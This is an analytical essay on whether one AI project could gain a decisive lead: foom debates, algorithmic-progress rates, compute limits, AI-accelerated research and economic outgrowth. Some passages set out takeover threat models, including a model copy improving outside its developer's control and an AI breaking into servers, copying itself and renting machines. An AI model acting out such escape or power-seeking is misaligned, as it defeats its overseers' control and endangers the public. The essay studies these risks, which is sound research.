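During the 2008 debate and its sequels, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated existing AI from superhuman AI, and that one or two might be enough. In his 2013 report, he described the conditions that would most favour a local takeoff. The winning project would make a basic improvement to its algorithms and not share it. It would have few serious rivals, and they would keep most of their research secret. Its AI could spread onto more hardware without splitting into parts that pursue different goals. Progress would speed up so much towards the end that rivals couldn't close a lead of seven days.

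Yudkowsky described self-improvement with a number *k*, borrowed from nuclear physics, that measures how much further improvement each improvement produces. If *k* is 0.5, a gain of 10 points leads to another 5, then 2.5, and the total never exceeds 20. If *k* is 1.1, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1, and they keep growing. Yudkowsky thought that a high enough *k* would produce a single winner whatever the other conditions were. In an example he called too extreme to be plausible, whoever finds a simple trick has superintelligence five seconds later, and no rival is likely to find the same trick in that time.

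Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is evolution. Natural selection can't plan ahead, and a gene that raises fitness by 3% takes about 875 generations to spread through half a million individuals. Yet modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus* in far less time than *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve. Yudkowsky inferred that engineers, who can plan, would be unlikely to get stuck at that stage. But by one estimate, natural selection also went through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms on the way to humans. So although evolution is decent evidence that a small change in design can greatly increase intelligence, it is poor evidence that a small team could find the change without a lot of trial and error.

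### A simple method that nobody has found

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the strongest recent case for the basement project. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argues roughly as follows:

1. Large language models will never be able to do everything people can, such as starting a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without help.
2. The human brain can do such things, and its learning method must be fairly simple, because the plan for building a brain fits in our genome.
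3. Someone will eventually discover a method like it. Running a human-level AI at human speed will take about one gaming graphics card, and so will training it.
4. Once the method does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research will take it to superintelligence, probably within two years.

Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes doesn't need the AI to improve itself. He thinks ordinary researchers could cover the last stretch.

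Everything else depends on step 1, which Byrnes states as a belief and doesn't defend in the essay. Language models have become much more capable since he wrote it, which counts against that belief. But none of Andon Labs' shopkeeping agents has come close to his billion-dollar company, so the question is still open.

Step 2 is reasonable, but a short plan can be hard to find. Byrnes concedes that neuroscientists have studied the brain's cortex for decades and still disagree about what its layers do. Critics ask why nobody has found such a valuable method already. Byrnes answers that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize. He also concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake.

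For step 4, he compares the method to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without human examples. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but making it far better than any human then takes little extra work. He adds that progress would be slow only if some bottleneck let the AI do impressive things but still held it back after hundreds of person-years of research. He can't think of one, but that is weak evidence because researchers often discover bottlenecks only when they reach them.

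Even if all four steps are right, a newcomer wins only if it keeps the method secret long enough. If one human-level AI needs an RTX 4090, or about a third of an H100e, a newcomer with 8 H100e could run 24 of them, while OpenAI could run over 5 million. Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks, so OpenAI could have its own version within a month of learning the method. He also expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such an AI once the method is known.

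His reply is that the first such AI would find a huge number of unused opportunities, such as chips that nobody has secured or bid up in price, and would use each one to get more. This could work if the newcomer's AI is already superhuman while everyone else is still using language models. If the method leaks while the AI is still only promising, the large projects will exploit most of those opportunities themselves.

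### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure progress in AI methods by how much less computation it takes each year to train a model of a given ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates. At a constant yearly rate, the time needed for an elevenfold gain is:

years = log 11 ÷ log (yearly gain)

| Estimate | Gain per year | Time to gain elevenfold | Gain in four months |
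|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 26 months | 1.4-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 16 months | 1.8-fold |
| Epoch AI essay's best guess | 10-fold | 12 months | 2.2-fold |
| Scher, 2025, median | 16-fold | 10 months | 2.5-fold |
| Scher, 2025, weighted average | about 60-fold | 7 months | 3.9-fold |

All of these are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 3-fold estimate runs from 1.5 to 64.

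The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The highest come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes some of the later stages. Aaron Scher grouped models by their scores on a set of benchmarks and measured how quickly the minimum training computation needed to reach each score fell.

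This shows how fast followers catch up, which can be much faster than the leaders advance. A follower knows that the result is possible and can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability for 3% of the training computation. Such figures usually leave out the computation used to train the larger model.

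Scher's method is also fragile, since the yearly gain was about 2-fold at one score and 30,000-fold at another. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that such a wide spread made the method unreliable. He added that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that many use more computation to answer a question, which isn't counted in training figures. But he agreed that 3-fold is too low for catching up. For one score, he forecast that the computation needed would fall roughly 13-fold in the year to September 2026, though he warned that even this would overstate progress. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

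The times in the table show how far ahead of its rivals a newcomer's methods would have to be. If methods improve 3-fold a year, the newcomer would need today the methods its rivals will have in 26 months. The catch-up rates are a poor guide to how quickly it could gain such a lead, because they measure how quickly a project can repeat what a leader has already done.

Repeating old results can become extremely cheap. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Byrnes suggests this breakdown of the 600-fold saving:

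6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better training text) = 600

The factors are guesses that he chose to fit the total. If they are roughly right, most of the saving came from things that anyone can buy or download, and nobody would pay much for a model like GPT-2 today.

Byrnes thinks that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), have improved the efficiency of language models less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. At that rate, an elevenfold gain takes nine years. If he is right, a newcomer has little chance of overtaking OpenAI with a better algorithm for language models, so his case for the basement project depends entirely on a different kind of AI.

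### The largest gains need large computers

Efficiency gains also depend on how much computing power a project has. Earlier work estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this estimate by removing improvements from a small model and measuring how much more computation it then needed. With these tests and a survey of other research, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold for small models. Over eleven years, that is at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, an elevenfold gain would take nearly six years.

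Most of the rest seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One is the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The other is the discovery that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the amount of computation that notable models typically used in 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The two changes together contributed a factor of about 1,300 (352 × 3.7).

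This partly supports Yudkowsky, because two insights produced most of the improvement. But projects with huge computers got most of the benefit, and a newcomer with 8 H100e would have gained far less from the same ideas. The gains from the separate improvements also didn't multiply together. If they had, the Transformer with all its later refinements would have needed 21.7 times less computation than the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Hanson's illustration of twenty insights that each double an AI's effectiveness is therefore probably too generous.

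The evidence is limited because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusions extend to about 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues also took their estimate for better training data from other papers and considered it highly uncertain. Epoch AI's essay suggests that data may account for much of the recent progress. If so, small projects may gain more than these experiments suggest, especially by distilling other people's models. However, large developers spend billions of dollars on data and keep much of it to themselves.

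### Why advantages leak

A developer can lose its lead in methods in several ways. Its researchers may publish their work. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, then a much smaller organisation, built its GPT models on it. Employees can also take what they know to a rival, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Competitors can study and imitate a product. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, using less training computation.

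Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Four months of progress is worth a factor of 1.4 to 3.9 (last column of the table), well short of eleven. That lag is only a rough guide to how long a newcomer could keep a secret, because it also reflects how much computing power each side has, and because a team of five that sells nothing may leak less than a company with thousands of employees and customers.

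Leaks help the newcomer first, because it starts with nothing and can use almost everything that others have published. Yudkowsky compared this to economic growth. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could cheaply import existing knowledge. Chimpanzees, by contrast, fell further behind our ancestors because genes didn't pass between the species. Today's AI projects are much more like countries than species. In 2013, Yudkowsky acknowledged that shared methods had sped up progress in open-source chess programs, and wrote that this had made him take a distributed takeoff more seriously.

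Once the newcomer is ahead, leaks help its rivals more. In the earlier example, the newcomer has 160,000 H100e and methods 100 times as efficient as OpenAI's, which puts it nine times ahead. If OpenAI copies the methods completely, the newcomer is eleven times behind again. Copying only enough of them for a ninefold improvement would bring OpenAI level.

Perfect secrecy would only delay this. If the newcomer stood still, OpenAI could make up the factor of nine without buying more chips. It would take two years if OpenAI improved its methods 3-fold a year, and less than one year at 10-fold. The newcomer therefore has to keep discovering new methods or turn its lead into something that can't leak, such as money, chips or long contracts. The newcomer could probably raise a lot of money in that time, because a factor of nine would be worth a great deal to investors. But it would have to show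 people what it had, which would make the secret harder to keep.

### Finding better methods takes computing power

Most ideas for improving AI fail, and researchers have to run experiments to find out which ones work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments among the things that could hold back research, along with human labour and the computing power for training and running models. A newcomer would usually have less of each than OpenAI.

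Researchers disagree about how far clever thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and computing power. If σ is well above 1, a developer can make up for missing computing power with more research labour. If it is 0, extra labour is useless without more computing power.

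If computing power *K* and labour *L* carry equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, research output *F* is:

*F* = (0.5 × *K*ʳ + 0.5 × *L*ʳ)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Set a large project's *K* and *L* to 1, and give the newcomer one-eleventh of the computing power. In their first model, Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58, which makes *r* about 0.61. The newcomer could then match the large project's research with about 2.5 times as much labour:

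0.5 × (1/11)⁰·⁶¹ + 0.5 × 2.5⁰·⁶¹ ≈ 1

In their second model, the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, no amount of labour would make up for a lack of computing power.

The first model counts computation, which became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. Developers bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that it can replace labour. The second model counts experiments near the size of the largest AI models. These experiments became more expensive relative to salaries because AI models grew so quickly, but developers kept paying for them, which suggests that researchers can't do without them.

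The data can't settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They based this on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The Transformer's inventors trained their largest model in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips, so a small team can find a very important method with modest hardware. Gundlach and colleagues also did their research on small models. But Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work well at small scale and badly at large scale.

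An idea can also look unimportant until someone tries it on a large model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations and improves it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. To discover this, researchers would have to test it at several sizes. If chips run at 30% of their peak speed, a single test with 10²⁵ operations would take:

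- 66 years on 8 H100e
- 29 hours on 160,000 H100e
- less than 3 hours on OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e

Nobody would use a whole fleet for one test, and researchers can often extrapolate from smaller tests. But a project with 8 H100e would have to guess which of its ideas improve with scale, while a project with 160,000 could test a few of the best ones, so the limit is much more serious for a newcomer that is still small. The limit would barely affect Byrnes's hypothetical method, which trains on a single graphics card. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a recent economic model, leaves out experiments but notes that the need for them could slow progress.

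### A copy outside its developer's control

One possible newcomer is a copy of a large developer's best model that runs outside the developer's control. It starts out as capable as the original, without the expense of training. But it has no better methods than the developer, so greater efficiency can't make up for its lack of hardware. A copy with 16,000 H100e would have a thousandth of the chips in operation at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had 109 times as many as the copy.

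If the copy never improved, it would soon lose its value. Open-weight models are four months behind, so anyone could download an equally good one in about four months. The copy could switch to those newer models, but it would have no advantage over anyone else who used them.

To keep up with the leading developers, the copy would have to improve as quickly as they do. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. If its methods also improve threefold a year, its total capacity for training new models grows 12-fold a year. Published research might give the copy most of the threefold gain, a few months late. The copy would still have to quadruple its hardware every year, or find a further fourfold gain in efficiency each year with less than a hundredth of OpenAI's computing power for experiments. Running many copies of itself would give it plenty of skilled labour, but OpenAI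 can run 109 times as many copies of the same model.

The copy would have a better chance if it kept improving its model after the large developers stopped improving theirs. Any improvement would then make its model the best, though OpenAI could still run many more copies of the older one. To make up for that factor of 109 through better methods alone, the copy would need more than four years if its methods improved 3-fold a year, or more than two years at 10-fold. Both figures are optimistic, because those rates come from a whole industry with far more computing power. Governments that could make every large developer stop could probably also limit how many chips the copy obtained. But the developers might be less willing to stop if they knew that such a copy was still improving.

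### Who predicted better in 2008?

Readers on LessWrong have argued over how well the predictions from the 2008 debate have held up. One reader went through the published debate and judged Hanson slightly ahead overall.

The reviewer credited Yudkowsky for dismissing Cyc, the hand-built database of common sense that Hanson admired. The reviewer credited Hanson on sharing, because most developers now use similar designs and an improvement to one system often works in others. Hanson also did better on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously, which fairly describes much of what has happened since 2012.

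Others disputed the scoring. Some pointed out that developers still train most new models from scratch, and that two language models can't easily exchange what they know except by training on each other's output. One argued that Hanson's general view would have led people to expect AI systems made of many specially engineered skills rather than one fairly simple model that can do many things. By that standard, Yudkowsky predicted better, although the reviewer couldn't find a clear statement of this prediction in the debate.

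Another reader imagined sending either today's chips or today's research papers back to 2008. The reader thought the papers would speed up progress more, because people would know what to build and would then buy the hardware. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the papers would have been much less useful on the computers of the time, since the Transformer's advantage shrinks on small machines. Large companies would still have learned from the papers what to spend their money on.

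The disagreement arises partly because people are judging different predictions. Yudkowsky was closer on how general a simple design could be, but Hanson did better on sharing and computing power, which matter more for a newcomer. So far, the best methods have spread quickly and have worked best for the projects with the most chips. If Byrnes is right that there is an undiscovered kind of AI that needs little computing power, the record of language models is a poor guide to what would happen after someone found it.

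## Could a large project outgrow the rest of the world?

If better methods keep favouring the projects with the most chips, one of those projects could plausibly use half of the world's AI computing power within ten years. Outgrowing the world economy would be much harder, because that takes factories, mines and power stations as well as chips.

### Copies on the training hardware

A large project can multiply its AI system without going online. When training ends, the same chips can run copies of the finished model. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked out how many in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He imagined a system that arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person working remotely can do. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that it takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations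 a second to run:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The amount of computation used to train the system could therefore run 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 1,000 times Google's workforce and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, which could soon bring their number into the billions.

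The same calculation gives a much smaller number for today's language models. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as writing does, so the computation that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens can write 45 trillion. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 1.6 billion a year:

45 trillion ÷ 1.6 billion ≈ 28,000 copies for a year

Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies is about ten thousand times higher, because he assumed that training would take far more computation relative to running the system. Reinforcement learning adds to the training computation, which raises the number of copies somewhat.

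But a developer has many more chips than it needs for one training run. Based on Epoch's estimate of how many tokens the world's chips could generate, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run 1 million to 44 million copies of a large open-weight model, each generating 50 tokens a second.

Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026 (Raj, *AI is now building AI*, 2026). The similarity to 28,000 is a coincidence. By Epoch's estimate, Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could have run at least 700,000 copies of the open-weight model, so the agents probably used a small part of its computing power. But Anthropic's own models may be much larger, and the agents' experiments need chips too.

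Experiments may well take more chips than running the agents. Dean (2025) predicted in *Compute Forecast* that at the end of 2027 the leading developer would use about 35% of its computing power for experiments and 20% for generating training data. Running a million copies of a superhuman AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, would take only 6%. The forecast depends on large gains in efficiency and is part of a scenario in which AI research speeds up dramatically during 2027.

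Karnofsky also considered a world that allows human-level AI on only a small part of its hardware. Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system could break into a few servers, copy itself, recruit some people and start renting more machines. A newcomer would have the most to gain here, because nobody else would be running human-level AI on those machines. At present, developers run as many copies as they can use profitably.

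### How long it takes to reach half

A project outgrows everyone else in computing power when its share passes 50%. Suppose it has a share *s* and its computing power grows *g* times as fast as everyone else's. If the project quadruples in a year and the others triple, *g* is 4/3. The ratio of its computing power to theirs, *s* ÷ (1 − *s*), is then multiplied by *g* every year, and it reaches 1 after:

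years = log((1 − *s*) ÷ *s*) ÷ log *g*

With *g* at 4/3:

| Starting share | Who had about that much at the end of 2025 | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | OpenAI and Anthropic together | 4.8 |
| 10.9% | OpenAI | 7.3 |
| 0.01% | A project with 1,600 H100e | 32 |
| 0.00005% | A newcomer with 8 H100e | 50 |

To reach half as quickly as OpenAI would, in 7.3 years, the newcomer would need a *g* of about 7.3. If everyone else triples each year, the newcomer would have to grow 22-fold a year for more than seven years.

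In Epoch AI's example, two developers start with a combined 20% of the world's AI chips. Their chips quadruple every year while the world's total, which includes theirs, triples. Their share therefore grows by a third every year and passes half after 3.2 years, instead of the 4.8 years it would take if the rest of the world's chips tripled. This can't go on for long, because once the two have 75%, another year at these rates would give them every AI chip in the world.

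Epoch used the example to warn that the leading developers' growth will soon depend on how fast the world can make chips. Companies were on course to spend almost $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's output. Once the leading developers hold most of the chips, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if that spending more than doubled every year. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's world output. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

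This cap would slow the largest developers, but a developer that already had half of the total would keep that share by growing at the same rate as everyone else.

### What the leaders earn

Developers need revenue, or investors who expect it, to keep buying computing power. Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI pointed out that tripling every quarter means growing about 80-fold a year, which is almost certainly unsustainable. Later figures are unconfirmed. News reports put Anthropic at close to $45 billion by May, and Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If both the $30 billion and the $65 billion are right, growth had slowed to about tenfold a year, the same rate as in 2025.

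Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. A report in August had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at just over $40 billion. Such a large rise in seven weeks would be surprising, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Together the two developers would then earn about $135 billion a year, while the industry spends almost $1 trillion on chips and data centres. The developers can use far more hardware than they could buy, because cloud companies build the data centres and charge rent over several years. But the cloud companies expect to get their money back, so a fall in the developers' revenue would quickly limit how much more hardware they could rent.

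The companies are still tiny compared with the world economy. At $70 billion, OpenAI's revenue would be less than a thousandth of the world's output. If it grew tenfold every year, it would pass half of today's output in under three years, which is mainly a reason to doubt that tenfold growth can last.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A project could escape these trends if its AI made AI research much faster. Anthropic tried to measure how close it is to this with an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no human involved. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that 26% of the work was at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, where AI does large parts of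 a task under close direction. Claude did not reach level 5 in any area. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

The index shows who does the work, but work could shift from people to AI without getting much faster. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI's boost to its staff's productivity would have to be about ten times as large as it was then to double the overall pace of progress. It also found no sustained doubling in its own data. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) disputed the estimate. If staff were already four times as productive, Anthropic's figure implied that doubling the pace would take a factor of about 40. Redwood, which works on AI safety, guessed that a factor of 5 would be enough, if that meant researchers did their work five times as fast. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project suggested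 about 8.

Newer evidence favours the lower figures. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examine its internal data and interview its staff for 11 weeks. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. Allowing for other sources of error, it thought the true factor could be anywhere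 from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said about an earlier model a few months before. METR considered this very weak evidence because the answers came from informal polls on Slack. But if the answers are even roughly right, the pace doubled when productivity had risen 6- to 12-fold. That is much closer to Redwood's and the AI Futures Project's estimates than to 40.

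Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

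The comparison may also exaggerate the change. According to Infobae, METR itself cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed it up further. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the investigation and wasn't confident about this.

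Estimates of the speed-up rose quickly during the autumn, from at least 1.5 in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in its report on Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 from METR. The rise may not mean that progress accelerated further, because METR's figure is higher than 1.7 only because it included models that Anthropic had not released, and all three estimates draw on much of the same data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), argues that without the unreleased models, one could still read the data as a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate of progress since. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

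METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought that Anthropic had also passed the point its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models were also getting better at AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

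METR's finding covers one company. If Anthropic made two years' progress every year while its competitors made one, it would gain a year on them each year. But OpenAI also uses its models for research, and says it is making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. If both companies double their pace, neither gains on the other, though both pull away from a newcomer that can't run thousands of research agents.

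Forethought's researchers expect AI to speed up science as a whole. According to them, human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total capacity for mental work is growing over 500 times as fast. If AI did the equivalent of 1% of human research and its capacity grew 20-fold a year, it would do 20% after one year and four times the human total after two. These figures combine all developers, so they don't show how one project would do against the others.

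### When is a lead large enough?

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other areas large enough for "complete world domination". A project could have such an advantage without holding most of the world's chips or money, for example if it had weapons nobody could defend against. Holding most of the chips also wouldn't guarantee the advantage, since a government might be able to switch them off.

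In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the result depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the leading project's head start. If the leader is four months ahead and takeoff lasts a week, it finishes before anyone else starts. If takeoff lasts ten years, others have plenty of time to copy it.

Bostrom expected a large project to be the first to copy a human brain into software, because that would take many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment. He was less sure that a large project would be the first to build AI. If AI needed many separate advances, a large project would probably win, but if only one important idea were missing, a small team or even one person might find it. He expected governments to watch promising projects and possibly take them over. The AI industry has since developed much more like his case of many advances.

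In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff can still produce a decisive advantage, because the advantage depends on how much better the leader's technology is. If a country needs a 30-year technological lead to dominate its rivals at the normal pace of progress, a three-year lead would be enough when progress is ten times as fast. A takeoff lasting several years could produce such a lead.

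The argument is valid as long as the lead in months stays the same while progress speeds up. The gap between open-weight and closed models is about four months. If progress is twice as fast as before, a four-month lead equals eight months of progress at the old pace. For it to equal 30 years, progress would have to be 90 times as fast as before. METR's factor of two is far below that, even if it has grown quickly.

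The leader might also be fewer months ahead as progress speeds up, because competitors can use better AI to study and copy its work. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader replied that secrets would become easier to keep, because once AI systems do all the research, no human employee would know enough to leak it and no human spy could join the team. The reader thought even a small country could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

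This would help a newcomer with a small staff as much as a large project. But it assumes that the AI systems stay loyal and that nobody can copy their parameters. It also describes a later stage. At present, thousands of people at the leading developers know how their models work.

### Outgrowing the world economy

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, examined whether a leader could dominate by economic growth alone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep the same relative sizes. Advanced AI could change this, because an economy could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger, so the largest economy would grow fastest. Davidson illustrates this with the formula:

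*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is the number of years and *k* sets how strongly size affects growth. With a *k* of 0.001, economies of 60 and 40 units start out growing at 6% and 4% a year:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

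The formula gives an infinite economy before year 17, so real growth would have to fall below the formula's by then. But the larger economy could pull far ahead before that happens.

Davidson then argues that economies that trade grow as a single economy, so a country with 25% of the world's output would lose to the other 75% if they worked together. The leader would need to start with more than half. He thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar change would take the United States from about 25% to around 70%.

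Even then, no country makes everything it needs. For example, if the United States stopped trading, it would have to recreate the chip-making machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Davidson supposes that a complete break might cut everyone's output by two-thirds. If output were doubling every year, the country would recover in about 19 months. It might also get favourable terms of trade just by threatening to stop trading.

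Davidson finds copying a more convincing obstacle. The leader has to invent new technology, which others can copy by buying a robot and taking it apart. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. Their AI might show German workers how to build better robots in a German factory, which would leave the robots in Germany. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large, well-organised effort to stop its technology from spreading.

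A group that cut everyone else off would also have reason to fear its own members. If 51 people out of 100 agree to outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold such a group together, and a single country's government could stop its regions from splitting off.

The leader might make its advantage permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that captured the rest would have far more energy than everyone else. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of the world's output could capture much more than 60% of that energy.

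### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks it is unlikely but surprisingly plausible that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need to monopolize the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and buying most of the chips. It would then control nearly all of the world's high-quality mental work.

It would still need machines, buildings and vehicles. The world has about $400 trillion worth of these, far too much for one company to buy. Davidson supposes that the company gets $1 trillion worth, uses it to build more, and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If its physical capital doubled every month:

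$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The company would then own more than the rest of the world. But Davidson himself estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double after human-level AI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later added that a company could reach much more capable AI by improving its software before it started building, which would make faster doubling more plausible.

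A company has some advantages over a country. It can refuse any sale that would help a competitor, whereas a government has to stop many separate companies from making such sales. It could also keep its best AI for itself and sell the second best, as long as nobody else offered anything better.

This last condition doesn't hold today. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times, about once every seven weeks. Some of these changes may be due to measurement error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so that interval covers more than five months of progress. But if measurement error can change who leads, nobody has been far ahead.

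The public index can also miss a lead, because developers use models internally before they release them. METR found that Anthropic had three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. A competitor might have similar models, so Anthropic may not know whether it is ahead either.

### Suppliers and governments

A developer that wanted half of the world's chips would depend on a few other companies. Dean estimates that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for making advanced chips, and that South Korea's SK Hynix has about 60% of the market for the fast memory those chips need. He expected memory and the packaging that connects it to the chip to limit growth in chip production to about 1.65-fold a year until 2027, and a shortage of factory capacity to limit it to about 1.25-fold a year after that. His forecast of about 18 million H100e by the end of 2025 was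 slightly below Epoch's later estimate of 20 million.

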